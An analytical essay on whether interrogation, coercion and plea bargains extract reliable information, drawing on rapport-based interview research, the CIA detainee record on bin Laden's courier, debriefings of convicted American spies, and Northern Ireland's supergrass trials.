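Laurence Alison's team at the University of Liverpool obtained rare recordings of British police questioning terrorism suspects. In *Why Tough Tactics Fail and Rapport Gets Results*, Alison, Alison and colleagues (2013) studied the behaviour of 58 police interrogators. The team's coding system, ORBIT, draws on more than 1,000 hours of footage, according to CREST's *Building good rapport in interviews*, which Alison and colleagues wrote. ORBIT is based partly on motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people work through mixed feelings and find their own reasons to change.

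A later study by the team covered 804 tapes of interviews with 75 suspects. The researchers compared the interviewers' use of four counselling skills and five broader strategies with how much each suspect engaged and how much information emerged (Medical Xpress, 2020). The University of Liverpool's *Compassionate approach to interrogation more effective, study shows* presents the results as new evidence that humane, respectful treatment encourages suspects to cooperate and disclose information.

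The tapes are valuable evidence because the suspects faced prison and some were determined not to help. But the 804 tapes come from 75 people, almost eleven each, and interviews with the same person tend to resemble one another, so the sample is effectively smaller than 804. A suspect's willingness to talk can also make the interviewer warmer, because it is easier to be warm towards someone who is chatting than someone who is silent. And because British police cannot lawfully torture suspects, the tapes show better and worse police interviewing but not the harshest methods.

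*Interviewing High Value Detainees* (Goodman-Delahunty, Martschuk and Dhami, 2014) came closer to that comparison by drawing on practitioners' and detainees' accounts of real interviews. It distinguished legalistic, physical, cognitive and social strategies, some coercive and some not. According to Charles Sturt University's *Crime and security interview techniques examined*, the findings justify more confidence in non-coercive methods when the stakes are high. *Disengaging and Rehabilitating High-Value Detainees* (Dhami, Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues, 2020), a later study by the same research group, recommends a comfortable room, fair treatment and patient, flexible questioning in interviews intended to help detainees leave extremism.

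Hearing from detainees is a strength, since an interrogator may not know why someone talked. But interrogators and detainees were both describing past events. Interrogators may prefer to remember themselves as humane, and detainees who were beaten may be unwilling to admit that the beating made them talk.

The High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group, a US government body that questions important terrorism suspects, reviewed much of this literature and concluded that non-coercive, rapport-based methods are the most effective way to get accurate information. It had funded much of the research it reviewed. It also paid for *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Practitioner-Designed Science-Based Interviewing and Interrogation Course*, in which Russano, Meissner and colleagues, one of whom had retired from the group, evaluated an interrogation course. More independent studies would help, although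 the group also has a strong interest in finding out what works because it has to question terrorists.

### Hassan Ghul and bin Laden's courier

American forces killed Osama bin Laden in Abbottabad, Pakistan, in May 2011, after the CIA tracked a courier known as Abu Ahmad al-Kuwaiti to the house where bin Laden was hiding. Two days later the CIA's director, Leon Panetta, told senators that the tip-off about the couriers had come from interviews with detainees. Senate staff were already studying the CIA's interrogations, and by the end of 2012 they had reviewed more than six million pages of its records. They did not interview CIA officers, because there was an ongoing criminal investigation and the agency would not compel its staff to appear.

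The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence points out that the CIA knew about al-Kuwaiti before any of its own detainees discussed him. In 2002 the agency was collecting intelligence on a phone number and an email address linked to him. That June, a man called Riyadh the Facilitator, who was held by a foreign government, said al-Kuwaiti often travelled to meet bin Laden.

The CIA replied that this was not enough to distinguish him from the many people who had known bin Laden, particularly before the September 11 attacks, and that he stopped using the number and the email address in 2002. That is a fair objection to calling the early reports critical, but the number was still useful in 2009, when analysts compared recordings from it with newer intercepts and concluded that a man in a particular area of Pakistan was probably al-Kuwaiti.

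Authorities in Iraqi Kurdistan captured Ghul, an al-Qaeda facilitator, in January 2004. Nada Bakos, a former CIA officer, later said Ghul had given the Kurds the crucial information over tea in a safe house, but the CIA told the committee it had found no record of this. Ghul then passed through US military custody to a CIA prison. Officers there questioned him without the agency's coercive techniques, and one recalled that he "opened up right away". They sent out 21 intelligence reports from this questioning.

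During these sessions Ghul said it was well known that bin Laden was always with al-Kuwaiti, whom he described as bin Laden's closest assistant. He guessed correctly that they lived in a house with a family somewhere in Pakistan, with very little security. He also guessed, wrongly, that bin Laden was near Peshawar.

The CIA then moved Ghul to another prison, where staff stripped him and made him stand against a wall for forty minutes with his hands above his head. The interrogators found him "somewhat arrogant and self important" and asked for permission to use coercive techniques. Headquarters agreed the same day. According to the committee, he provided nothing more of substance about al-Kuwaiti while the interrogators used these techniques or afterward.

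The CIA disagrees. It says that after he was coerced, Ghul stated that al-Kuwaiti had passed a letter from bin Laden to Abu Faraj in late 2003, which was more definite than his earlier speculation. According to the committee's account of a 2007 CIA document, Ghul had reported a late-2003 message before he was coerced. The underlying cables remain largely secret, so outsiders cannot settle the point. The Washington Times (2014) reported that Senator Saxby Chambliss, the committee's senior Republican, and his staff read the same records as the Democrats and reached the opposite conclusion. But the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Minority Views*, which presents the Republicans' position, is a critique of the study and not a separate investigation.

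On either account, Ghul had linked al-Kuwaiti closely to bin Laden before anyone coerced him. The CIA accepts this but calls what he said speculation. The case therefore gives little support to the claim that coercion was needed to find the courier.

The CIA has a better argument about Shkai, a town in Pakistan's tribal areas. It acknowledges that Ghul gave some details about al-Qaeda members there before coercion, but says that afterwards he met experts and pointed out specific buildings, including one called the Bachelor House. However, the interrogators had not considered him cooperative enough to meet those experts earlier. The CIA changed both his treatment and the people questioning him, so either change could have produced the extra detail.

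### What the other detainees said

The CIA's best example concerning the courier is Ammar al-Baluchi, whom Pakistani authorities arrested in April 2003. The agency says he was the first detainee to reveal, after coercion, that al-Kuwaiti carried messages to and from bin Laden. According to the committee, however, he had already talked about al-Kuwaiti in foreign custody, and his later statements were inconsistent. On 19 May, two days after the CIA began using coercion, he said he had fabricated information the day before. Under further questioning, he said al-Kuwaiti's brother was going to take over as bin Laden's courier. In June he reported rumours that al-Kuwaiti was a courier, but he withdrew this in January 2004.

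Coercion may therefore have produced a true and important lead, but the lead came with made-up claims and a retraction. The CIA needed other evidence, including what Ghul had said before he was coerced, to decide which version to believe.

Mohammed and Abu Faraj, who probably knew more, were even less helpful. CIA interrogators waterboarded Mohammed at least 183 times. He later claimed al-Kuwaiti was not a courier and had turned to family life after marrying in 2002. Abu Faraj swore he did not know al-Kuwaiti. In 2007 CIA officers took these denials as a sign that al-Kuwaiti mattered, but they could do so only because other detainees had said he worked closely with both men.

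The CIA stated in a 2012 review that 13 detainees in its custody had given information about al-Kuwaiti after coercion. The committee found that seven of the 13 had also given some before it. Of the other six, five had not been questioned in any depth before the coercion began. Three of those five gave information that the CIA judged to be deliberately misleading, and two gave limited confirmation of what it already knew. The sixth, Abu Zubaydah, offered only speculation, three years after he was coerced. Nobody can say what the five would have told a patient interviewer, because the CIA did not try that approach before coercing them.

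By May 2008 CIA headquarters was advising its officers to detain the courier only as a last resort, because no detainee had given the agency usable intelligence on bin Laden's location. The agency hoped to learn more by following the courier than by questioning him.

The same records include a clear example of a name obtained without force. Majid Khan, an al-Qaeda associate, was in Pakistani custody in March 2003. According to a CIA cable, a foreign officer talked quietly with him alone for about ten minutes and established an excellent rapport. The interrogators went over his biography for an hour and a half, then picked apart his story about a honeymoon in Bangkok. Khan slumped in his chair and said he would reveal everything. A few days later he identified a photograph of Iyman Faris, an Ohio truck driver whom Mohammed had told to buy tools for an attack on a bridge.

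The FBI reopened its investigation of Faris on 6 March, after an intercepted phone call, and Khan picked out his photograph on the 11th. Mohammed identified him only on the 17th, but the CIA later told policymakers that it had identified Faris by coercing Mohammed. By the 17th, Mohammed's interrogators were asking detailed questions drawn from emails to suggest that they already knew a great deal, much as Scharff had done. Because the CIA was also coercing Mohammed during the same period, his answer doesn't show which method worked.

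### The argument for coercion

*Psychological Perspectives on Interrogation*, a reply by psychologists, notes that former Vice President Dick Cheney and former CIA director Michael Hayden credited the CIA's methods with intelligence that led to bin Laden. A more careful argument for coercion does not depend on this case. Some captives will never talk willingly, as Julius Rosenberg showed by staying silent until his execution. If an attack is hours away, there may be no time to win a captive over. And some answers are easy to check, such as the address of a bomb factory, so interrogators can discard the lies and use the truth. On this view, coercion can be unreliable and still produce more useful information than silence would.

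The radio security checks that the Germans sometimes extracted by torture in wartime France offer some support, because a test message could confirm them.

But checking a captive's answers takes time that an interrogator in an emergency doesn't have. A captive who knows when the attack will happen can send police to the wrong address and has to hold out for only a few hours. Checking also catches only false answers and misses what a captive leaves out. Leon Wolters, for instance, gave up his lodger to the Germans but not his brother.

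Names are usually harder to check than addresses or radio codes. If Ben accuses a neighbour, police may find that she has visited the railway station and owns a camera, which proves nothing. They could spend weeks investigating her while Marta leaves the country.

Coercion does not always save time, either. On 13 June 2002 CIA headquarters suggested asking Abu Zubaydah about al-Kuwaiti, but his interrogators apparently did not. Five days later the agency isolated him for 47 days without questioning him, then began the coercive techniques. His interrogators first raised al-Kuwaiti's name in July 2003, and he said he did not know it. Khan, by contrast, began to talk during a single interview. He may have been unusually easy to persuade. Researchers still want evidence and training suited to urgent interviews.

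Before 2001, the CIA had warned from its own experience that coercion "will probably result in false answers". After defending the value of some detainee reporting, its director wrote in 2013 that he considered the enhanced techniques inappropriate and would not allow officers to use them again. International law also prohibits torture, even in an emergency and even if it would produce a true answer.

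### What remains unknown

The experiments can accurately check whether what a participant reveals is true, because the researchers wrote the secrets. But a student who reveals too much does not risk prison or the loss of a friend. Training studies have used more realistic interviewers. In *Eliciting information from human sources*, Oleszkiewicz, Granhag and Kleinman (2017) trained half of 64 experienced Norwegian police handlers in Scharff's method and compared them with colleagues using their usual approach. In *The Scharff technique*, Granhag, Oleszkiewicz and colleagues (2020) ran a similar study with 37 military officers. Neither study could recreate the fear and loyalty of a captured agent.

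Real cases involve high stakes but don't allow a fair comparison between coercion and other methods. The CIA held at least 119 people and used its enhanced techniques on 39, but it did not choose the 39 at random. It coerced Ghul because interrogators thought he was holding back. Detainees like him might reveal less than others because they were more determined, or more because they knew more, whatever the effect of the method. Researchers can't solve this problem with an experiment, because randomly assigning prisoners to torture would be a crime.

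Some successes of coercion may still be secret, as its supporters can reasonably say, and so may some failures, including false names that led to innocent people and leads that officers missed while chasing those names. The CIA destroyed videotapes of two detainees' interrogations in 2005. It admits that it never carried out a comprehensive, independent analysis of whether the techniques worked, and says that nobody can know whether it could have obtained the same information in other ways. It released its response to the Senate again in April 2025, largely unchanged and still extensively redacted, according to The Black Vault's *CIA reprocesses detention program record under FOIA*.

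## Plea bargains and debriefings of American spies

American prosecutors can put great pressure on a captured spy without physical force. They can seek life imprisonment, or occasionally death, then accept a lesser sentence if he agrees to tell everything. In the best-known cases since the 1980s, the government has learned a good deal from these bargains about secrets it had already lost. The bargains have led to few new arrests, partly because several of the most damaging spies worked almost alone.

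### From first offer to sentence

Suppose the FBI has arrested Marta, the courier in the invented network. Her lawyer outlines to prosecutors what she could tell them, an offer that lawyers call a proffer. If they are interested, they usually question Marta under a short written agreement. They typically promise not to use her words as evidence in their main case, but the FBI can still follow up any lead she provides. This stage is risky for Marta because she has to show that she knows something useful before prosecutors have agreed to a plea deal. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who sold secrets to Moscow, had already spoken to officials by the time he pleaded guilty in July 2001, according to CBS News.

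Victor Manuel Rocha, a former American ambassador to Bolivia who had secretly worked for Cuba since 1973, signed a plea agreement on 12 April 2024. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint to Revoke Naturalization* (2026) includes it as an exhibit. The agreement required him to answer questions truthfully and completely, hand over documents, testify when called and work undercover if asked. He promised not to protect anyone "through false information or omission" and not to accuse anyone falsely. He also had to stay away from journalists until the debriefing was over.

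Some spies must also take polygraph tests, which record changes in breathing, pulse and sweating as a person answers questions. CNN (2001) reported that Hanssen would take them during six months of questioning by the FBI and CIA. Rocha's cooperation terms did not mention them. A polygraph is a weak check on a trained agent, and Cuba taught at least one of its American spies how to beat it. Investigators can check answers more reliably by comparing them with bank records, travel and stolen documents.

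The reward can take several forms, including a shorter recommended sentence. Bryan Underwood, an American guard in Guangzhou, had tried to sell secrets to China. In his plea agreement, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Bryan Underwood* (2012), the two sides calculated that pleading guilty lowered his offence level under the federal sentencing guidelines from 39 to 36. For a first offender, that reduced the recommended range from 262–327 months to 188–235, or by about six years at the lower end.

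Prosecutors can ask the judge to reduce a cooperator's sentence further, either before sentencing under guideline 5K1.1 or afterwards under Rule 35(b). Underwood's prosecutors said they did not intend to do either. These provisions reward substantial help in investigating or prosecuting *someone else*. Marta has much more to offer than Dana, though Dana may be less guilty. A spy who worked alone has nobody to inform on, so prosecutors who want to know what he gave away have to bargain over the charges, an agreed sentence or the death penalty.

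Rocha and the prosecutors agreed on fifteen years, the maximum for the two counts he admitted, and the government dropped the other thirteen counts. The judge sentenced him the day he pleaded guilty. In other cases the court delays sentencing. Defense Human Resources Activity, a Pentagon agency, records that Jean-Philippe Wispelaere, an Australian who stole American documents, was sentenced to fifteen years only after the government announced that he had kept his side of the bargain.

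A spy who lies after pleading guilty can lose the benefits of the deal and still stand convicted. Peter Debbins, a former Special Forces officer who spied for Russia, reached a *Plea Agreement* (2020) with the U.S. Attorney for the Eastern District of Virginia. If he deliberately gave false or incomplete information, the government would be released from its promises. Debbins could not withdraw his guilty plea, and prosecutors could use everything he had told them against him. They would first have to persuade a judge that he had more likely than not broken the agreement.

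### Why prosecutors often prefer a plea

A trial may force the government to reveal how it caught the spy and the secrets it is trying to protect. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets judges approve summaries of some secret evidence, but the defendant must still be able to contest the case against him.

The Justice Department and the CIA could not agree on how to prosecute Clyde Conrad, a retired army sergeant in West Germany who had sold NATO war plans to Hungary. According to *Lessons Learned from Historical Counterintelligence Case Studies* (Camp, 2019), the department insisted on complete openness in court, while the CIA wanted to protect its sources. They left the prosecution to the West Germans despite the risk of a lenient sentence, partly because Conrad was living in Germany as a civilian and neither the FBI nor the American military police could arrest him there.

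Prosecutors charged Rocha with acting as a Cuban agent but not with handing over secrets. A spying charge would have required sensitive evidence, such as proof that he had given Cuba top-secret information, according to the Miami Herald's *U.S. moves to strip citizenship from former ambassador who spied for Cuba*. The plea also averted a trial that would have shown the public more of what he did for Havana (Goodman and Mustian, 2026, *Prosecutors aim to strip U.S. citizenship from diplomat-turned-spy*).

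A spy convicted at trial does not have to explain anything. In the Los Angeles Times' *Hanssen Pleads Guilty to Spying*, Deputy Attorney General Larry Thompson says prosecutors did not seek Hanssen's execution because officials needed his cooperation to measure the damage.

Prosecutors do try some spies. In 2025 a jury convicted Jinchao Wei, a Navy sailor who had sold information about his ship to a Chinese intelligence officer. The judge sentenced him to sixteen and a half years, according to Court Watch's *Open to Work for America's Enemies*. Much of the evidence was Wei's correspondence with his handler, which prosecutors could show a jury without exposing an informant.

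### The Conrad ring

Conrad's ring grew as each member recruited the next. Zoltan Szabo, a Hungarian-born American sergeant, began working for Hungarian military intelligence in 1971. Four years later he recruited Conrad, who looked after classified documents at the headquarters of the 8th Infantry Division. Conrad recruited a subordinate, Roderick Ramsay, giving him small errands before asking him for secrets. The brothers Imre and Sandor Kercsik, Hungarian-born doctors living in Sweden, carried stolen papers in their medical bags.

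Investigators found Conrad without help from a captive. According to Quinn's *Clyde Conrad arrested for espionage, August 23, 1988* (2013), an army account, the search began with a CIA warning that Moscow had American war plans. Army investigators drew up a profile of the likely thief, and by 1986 they had settled on Conrad. He had two new cars and no second job, and had not noticed for several months that his retirement pay was missing.

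German police arrested Conrad on 23 August 1988. Swedish police detained the Kercsiks at the same time to keep the suspects from warning one another, the head of Sweden's security police said in the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-GI Seized as Top Spy in Ring Selling NATO Secrets*. The authorities had watched the doctors for several years, so their arrest did not depend on a confession by Conrad. It is less clear how investigators identified Szabo, who had moved to Austria. An Austrian court convicted him of espionage, but he never stood trial in the United States.

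The FBI probably found Ramsay because he had worked under Conrad. Agents in Tampa, Florida, opened an investigation, but after nine days FBI headquarters ordered them to stop contacting him, and they lost track of him for more than a year. By October 1989 ABC News was calling Ramsay about Conrad, and it later named him on air. By then the FBI was learning a lot from its interviews with him, but the publicity led his mother to consider hiring a lawyer, who would very likely have told him to stop talking until he had a deal.

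The FBI arrested Ramsay on 7 June 1990, the day after the German court convicted Conrad. He was already cooperating, according to The Roanoke Times' *Spy Case Called Damaging* (1990), so a later plea bargain does not explain everything he disclosed. He said he had videotaped hundreds of documents in one week in December 1985. Joe Navarro, who led the FBI's investigation, said Ramsay could remember details from papers he had not seen for five or six years. But FBI headquarters refused to believe his account of how much the ring had stolen, although Camp writes that substantial evidence supported it.

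Ramsay was very likely the source for the next two arrests. He had recruited soldiers of his own, including Jeffrey Rondeau and Jeffery Gregory. He looked for drug users because he thought they would be easier to win over, as *Ramsay Recruited Drug Users* describes. Ramsay had kept this recruiting from Conrad, so he is the obvious person to have named the two men. The FBI arrested Rondeau in October 1992 and Gregory the following April, and each was sentenced to eighteen years.

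It is unclear who or what led the FBI to Kelly Warren, whom it did not arrest until 1997. She was a clerk at the division's headquarters from 1986 to 1988, and Conrad recruited her to keep documents coming after he had left the army. Ramsay's own spying had ended by 1986, so he may never have heard of her. She pleaded guilty and was sentenced to twenty-five years in prison.

Ramsay could have received life in prison. The judge gave him thirty-six years and said Ramsay's cooperation had persuaded him to be more lenient, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Soldier Gets Prison Term for Selling Secrets*. His sentence was still twice as long as that of either man he had recruited.

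Ramsay may also have played down his profits. He admitted to receiving $20,000, while Navarro told a magistrate that the true figure might be as high as $5 million. The smaller sum is easier to believe, because the German court ordered Conrad, who ran the ring, to forfeit $1.7 million, and Ramsay had been reduced to sleeping in his car.

### Walker's evidence against Whitworth

A bargain can also help convict someone who is already in custody. John Walker, a retired Navy communications specialist, had been selling codes to the Soviet Union since the late 1960s. He recruited his friend Jerry Whitworth, a Navy radioman, and later his brother Arthur and son Michael. Walker's former wife, Barbara, reported him to the FBI in November 1984.

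Agents arrested John Walker in May 1985, after he had left a bag of secret papers beside a road in Maryland. The bag contained documents from his son Michael's ship, and other papers helped the agents identify Jerry Whitworth. All three of Walker's recruits were in custody within about two weeks.

Walker pleaded guilty that October, so his bargain could not have led to any of these arrests. He accepted life imprisonment and agreed to testify against Whitworth, and in return Michael received twenty-five years. A jury convicted Whitworth in 1986, and the judge sentenced him to 365 years. Walker testified against only one former recruit, while prosecutors in Northern Ireland and Italy in the same decade used accomplices' testimony in mass trials.

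Whitworth might have bargained before Walker did, but he hesitated. In 1984 someone wrote anonymously to the FBI, offering to expose a spy ring in return for immunity, and then broke off contact. The FBI later concluded that the writer was Whitworth.

### Montes and Velázquez

Ana Montes, a leading Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), had a new name to give. The FBI arrested her on 21 September 2001, and she pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit espionage on 19 March 2002. The charge could carry the death penalty. According to The Washington Post, prosecutors agreed to a twenty-five-year sentence if she told them everything she knew about Cuban intelligence.

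Montes said that Marta Rita Velázquez, whom she had met at graduate school in Washington, had helped recruit her. *Woman indicted in Cuba spy case is in Sweden* (Popkin, 2013) cites law enforcement sources who say the FBI first learned about Velázquez in late 2002, after debriefing Montes. A grand jury indicted Velázquez in February 2004. Prosecutors allege that she introduced Montes to a Cuban intelligence officer in 1984, accompanied her to Cuba for training and helped her get the job at the DIA. Montes therefore appears to have identified Velázquez to the FBI and provided much of the case against her.

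By then Velázquez had moved to Stockholm, and Sweden does not extradite people for espionage. She had kept her job as a legal officer at the government's foreign aid agency for nine months after Montes's arrest. She resigned in June 2002, after press reports that Montes had pleaded guilty and was cooperating, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Unsealed Indictment Charges Former U.S. Federal Employee with Conspiracy to Commit Espionage*. The court kept the indictment sealed until April 2013.

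News of the plea bargain seems to have warned Velázquez, the one person it might have caught. A secret plea might have kept her in Washington for longer, but that would have helped the FBI only if Montes had named her quickly. The debriefings began in the spring of 2002, so it is odd that the FBI did not hear about Velázquez until late that year. Montes may have withheld her friend's name until Velázquez was safe, or Popkin's sources may have been imprecise about the date.

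The debriefings also covered the damage Montes had done and the methods the Cubans had used. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) draws on more than forty transcripts, the last from mid-2004, well after her sentencing. A separate team published a damage assessment in January 2005. In Spyscape's *The Queen of Cuba, Part 1*, Peter Lapp, one of the FBI agents on the case, recalls his shock at learning from Montes that she had met Cuban officers in person over lunch in Washington.

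Montes's account of her own work was less useful. She denied slanting her reports in Cuba's favour, but The Washington Times (2003) quotes an official as saying that the government was checking everything she had helped write. The checks were sensible because she still had her reputation as an analyst to defend.

### Ames, Hanssen and Rocha

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, pleaded guilty in April 1994. He was sentenced to life in prison, and his cooperation helped his wife, Rosario, who had known about his spying, get a sentence of just over five years. He had no other American accomplices to name. He could identify the Soviet officials he had betrayed, but Moscow had already executed at least ten of them.

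His account also suggested that there was a second spy, because it did not explain all the CIA's and FBI's losses. Investigators then spent years pursuing an innocent CIA officer. They identified Hanssen only after a former Russian intelligence officer sold them material from his file in 2000.

Hanssen had even fewer names to offer. According to his lawyer, Plato Cacheris, he had never met any Russians, so he could not pick out a handler from photographs as Fuchs had picked out Gold. His debriefing mainly covered what he had given away. Crime Library reports 200 hours of interviews over 75 days and two polygraph tests. It quotes a government assessment that calls his answers "often contradictory, inconsistent, or illogical" and his supposedly poor memory an excuse.

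On paper, prosecutors had far more leverage over Hanssen than MI5 had over Anthony Blunt, because they could cancel the agreement if Hanssen did not cooperate fully. But cancelling it would have led to the trial that the government had made the deal to avoid. A guest on PBS's *Spy Fallout* also doubted that Hanssen could have received a death sentence, because the relevant acts predated the law that allowed it. Cacheris told reporters that cancellation was "highly unlikely" (CNN, 2001). The agreement held, and Hanssen received a life sentence in May 2002.

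The U.S. Department of Justice said that Rocha's plea bargain required him to help with any assessment of the damage he had caused. Officials debriefed him for several months, but Goodman and Mustian report that it is unclear what the officials learned. The government has not publicly attributed any arrest to his cooperation.

In May 2026 the government sued to revoke Rocha's citizenship, citing what he had admitted when he pleaded guilty. The plea agreement expressly allowed this, but lawyers for future spies may still be more cautious about what their clients admit.

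### Reasons to talk and reasons to lie

A spy facing life in prison or execution has a strong reason to tell investigators what they already know, since they can catch him if he denies it. He has less reason to volunteer a payment, a friend or a betrayal they have never heard of. If he wants to cooperate as little as possible, he can confirm the evidence and withhold the rest, which is roughly what the government suspected Hanssen of doing.

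Prosecutors can increase the pressure on a spy through the spy's family. Michael Walker and Rosario Ames were guilty themselves, and they received lighter sentences because their relatives cooperated. Officials did not believe Hanssen's wife, Bonnie, was criminally responsible, but the government linked her survivor's pension of about $39,000 a year to her own cooperation.

In the Los Angeles Times' *Accused Spy Cuts Deal to Save His Life*, a former FBI official complains about paying a traitor's family for life but calls it a small price for learning what Hanssen knew. John Martin, a former head of the Justice Department's counterespionage section, sees no reason to punish a wife when there is no sign she took part.

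This kind of leverage may persuade a spy to talk when he would otherwise stay silent. It also gives him a reason to leave out anything that incriminates the relative he is trying to protect, or to accuse someone else. For example, David Greenglass, whose bargain protected his wife, testified against his sister.

### The counts

Eight people in the Conrad ring were caught or convicted: Szabo, Conrad, the two Kercsiks, Ramsay, Rondeau, Gregory and Warren. Ramsay's cooperation very likely led to the arrests of Rondeau and Gregory, an average of 0.25 further arrests for each of the eight. The FBI had already arrested all four members of Walker's ring when he made his plea deal, so the deal added a witness but no arrests.

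Montes exposed one person, whom prosecutors indicted but could not arrest. The debriefings of Ames, Hanssen and Rocha led to no known further arrests. These six cases produced seventeen captives, including Rosario Ames, whom the FBI arrested with her husband. Cooperation probably led to two arrests, or about 0.12 per captive. The true figure may be higher if the government or an ally dealt secretly with agents exposed in debriefings.

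## Supergrasses in Northern Ireland and pentiti in Italy

Most of the American spies had few accomplices left to name by the time they made deals. Christopher Black, whom police arrested in Belfast in November 1981, could name dozens. He belonged to the Provisional IRA, which was fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland, and prosecutors used his evidence against 37 people in a single trial.

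Witnesses like Black became known as supergrasses. Steven Greer's *Supergrasses* (1995), a study of the Northern Irish trials, defines them as informers or suspects willing to testify against their alleged former confederates in return for immunity, a lenient sentence or a new identity. The Italian equivalent is a pentito, "one who has repented", though many pentiti changed sides because they faced prison or their former friends wanted them dead.

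The Northern Irish courts later cleared more than half of the people they had convicted on Black's testimony, and by the end of 1986 the supergrass system had collapsed. Italy's highest criminal court upheld most of the convictions from its largest Mafia trial, and Italian prosecutors still use pentiti.

### Christopher Black's evidence

The Polish legal scholar Lach summarises Greer's three reasons why the supergrass system developed: the police had built up their intelligence work, they were finding it harder to get confessions, and loyalty was weakening among paramilitaries who had just finished one prison sentence and faced another.

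Black admitted several offences and said he had joined the IRA in 1975. He belonged to its unit in Ardoyne and Oldpark, in north Belfast. The IRA had reorganised itself into cells in the late 1970s to limit the damage from such arrests, but cells offer little protection when the members are neighbours. Lord Fitt, a former MP for West Belfast, said in a House of Lords debate (Hansard, 1985) that everyone in the Catholic districts knew who had carried out the murders there. Nobody would testify to this until Black agreed to do so in return for immunity.

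The trial opened in December 1982. According to Stephens and McCloskey (2020), in *The Queen v Kevin Barry John Artt*, 33 men and five women faced 184 counts, and the court heard more than 550 witnesses over 117 days. In August 1983 the judge, Mr Justice Kelly, convicted 35 of the 38 defendants.

Their sentences came to about 4,000 years in total, but some of those convicted had done very little. Macau Daily Times' *1983*, which reprints a BBC report, says Kelly freed 13 people with suspended sentences or discharges because their community had put them under "enormous pressure" to help. One was a postman who had lent his uniform to a gunman, and another was the postman's mother, who had burned it afterwards.

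Black gave no evidence against the 38th defendant, Kevin Artt. Police arrested Artt a week after they arrested Black and interviewed him 17 times, for more than 32 hours. Artt said detectives showed him a newspaper headline about an IRA supergrass and told him two men were going to testify against him. On the third day he confessed to murdering a prison governor. If his account is right, the police used the fear of supergrasses to get his confession, although no supergrass accused him in court.

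Artt escaped from prison in September 1983 and went to the United States. In 2020 the Court of Appeal quashed his convictions. Forensic tests had found impressions of earlier drafts on the police interview notes, which showed that detectives had rewritten pages they told the trial judge were written at the time.

### One judge and one witness

Northern Ireland suspended juries in terrorist cases in 1973 because paramilitaries intimidated jurors and witnesses. A single judge decided both the law and the facts in these trials, which were called Diplock courts after the judge who recommended them. In England a judge had to warn the jury that it was dangerous to convict on an accomplice's word without corroboration, and a Diplock judge had to give himself the same warning.

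The Attorney General explained in a written answer (Hansard, 1986) that lawyers used "corroboration" in two senses. Suppose Ben, from the invented network, testifies that Carl photographed a depot on a particular Tuesday. If police find a photograph of the depot taken that day, it suggests that Ben is telling the truth about the crime, but it is only supporting evidence because anyone could have taken the photograph. If they also find Carl's fingerprints on the camera, they have corroboration in the strict sense, because the fingerprints are independent evidence that connects Carl with the crime. A judge could convict without either kind of evidence, although the Attorney General said prosecutors were very unlikely to bring such a case.

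The difference matters because an insider can describe a real crime accurately and still lie about who committed it. Lord Gifford, a barrister who had investigated the system for a civil liberties trust, gave the Lords five reasons to expect a supergrass to lie: he has to name many people to be worth a deal, and he will play down his own part, settle old grudges, present gossip as knowledge and tell the police what he thinks they want to hear.

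Black's statement ran to 63 closely typed pages, and his evidence in court barely differed from it. Kelly found this consistency convincing. Gifford replied that Black might have had a good memory or might have memorised his statement. *Converting Terrorists* (Hillyard and Percy-Smith, 1984) also describes how supergrasses were trained to present their evidence. Fitt complained that the authorities could not win, since critics called a consistent witness rehearsed and an inconsistent one a liar. He was right that this is unfair to the witness, but it is also a good reason to require other evidence.

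On 17 July 1986 the Court of Appeal quashed 18 of the 22 convictions before it. The court found that Kelly had overestimated Black's honesty, according to *The Black Appeal* (1986), a confidential government briefing. The Department of Foreign Affairs' *Meeting with P.J. McGrory, Belfast, 24 July 1986* (1986), an Irish diplomat's note of a talk with a defence solicitor, adds that by the fifteenth day of the trial Kelly had decided Black was one of the best witnesses he had ever heard, and then found it difficult to believe any evidence that contradicted Black.

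McGrory recalled substantial supporting evidence against all but two of those cleared. If so, evidence that a crime had happened as Black described was not enough to uphold the convictions. However, the judges did not make strict corroboration compulsory, which somewhat reassured officials.

### How the supergrass system collapsed

Many supergrasses withdrew before a verdict. Lord Longford, who opened the 1985 debate, cited figures from the *Guardian* showing that, of 25 supergrasses in four years, 15 had retracted their evidence and the courts had rejected that of another four. Paramilitaries pressured supergrasses' families. The IRA kidnapped the father of Raymond Gilmour, an informer in Londonderry, and held him for months. Gilmour testified anyway, but in December 1984 the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Lowry, refused to believe him, and 35 defendants went free.

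Courts convicted about 81 percent of defendants in trials with accomplice evidence in 1983, 36 percent in 1984 and 50 percent in 1985. The Attorney General cited the acquittals as a sign that judges were careful. They were, but the acquittals also show that prosecutors had charged many people on evidence judges would not accept. Some of those people had spent more than two years in custody awaiting trial.

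The Court of Appeal overturned many of the convictions that prosecutors did win. In 1984 it quashed the convictions of 14 people accused by Joseph Bennett, a member of the Ulster Volunteer Force (UVF), a Protestant paramilitary group. In December 1986, five months after the Black judgment, it cleared 24 people convicted on the word of Harry Kirkpatrick, who had belonged to a smaller republican group. Some convictions survived, including those based on the evidence of Kevin McGrady, who had given himself up after a religious conversion. Gifford knew of no other supergrass who even claimed to have had a change of heart while still free.

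The system's defenders argued that it had saved lives. Viscount Brookeborough said in the 1985 debate that violence in North Belfast had fallen by 70 percent after the Black case and that the intelligence was valuable even when a judge rejected the evidence. Removing so many active IRA members probably reduced violence for a while. But most of the offences in the trial dated from 1981, when ten republican prisoners died on hunger strike and tension was extreme, so some of the fall would probably have happened anyway.

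Longford's example shows how hard it was to judge these cases. His host in Belfast, John Bingham, had been sentenced to 20 years on a supergrass's evidence and cleared on appeal. The supergrass said Bingham had run guns from two uncles in America, but Bingham had no uncles there. Brookeborough replied that Bingham was well known locally for his position in the UVF. Both men could have been right, because a witness can invent a crime and accuse someone who does belong to the organisation.

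Protestants as well as Catholics objected to uncorroborated supergrass evidence. In a February 1985 poll quoted in the debate, 81 percent of Catholics and 46 percent of Protestants said courts should not admit it, while 10 percent of Catholics and 35 percent of Protestants said they should.

The Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005 later gave such bargains a statutory basis. Offenders who helped prosecutors could make written agreements and receive reduced sentences in open court, and a judge could increase the sentence if they broke the agreement. In *Transparency key to supergrass success*, O'Rawe describes the Act as in some ways bringing the 1980s system full circle.

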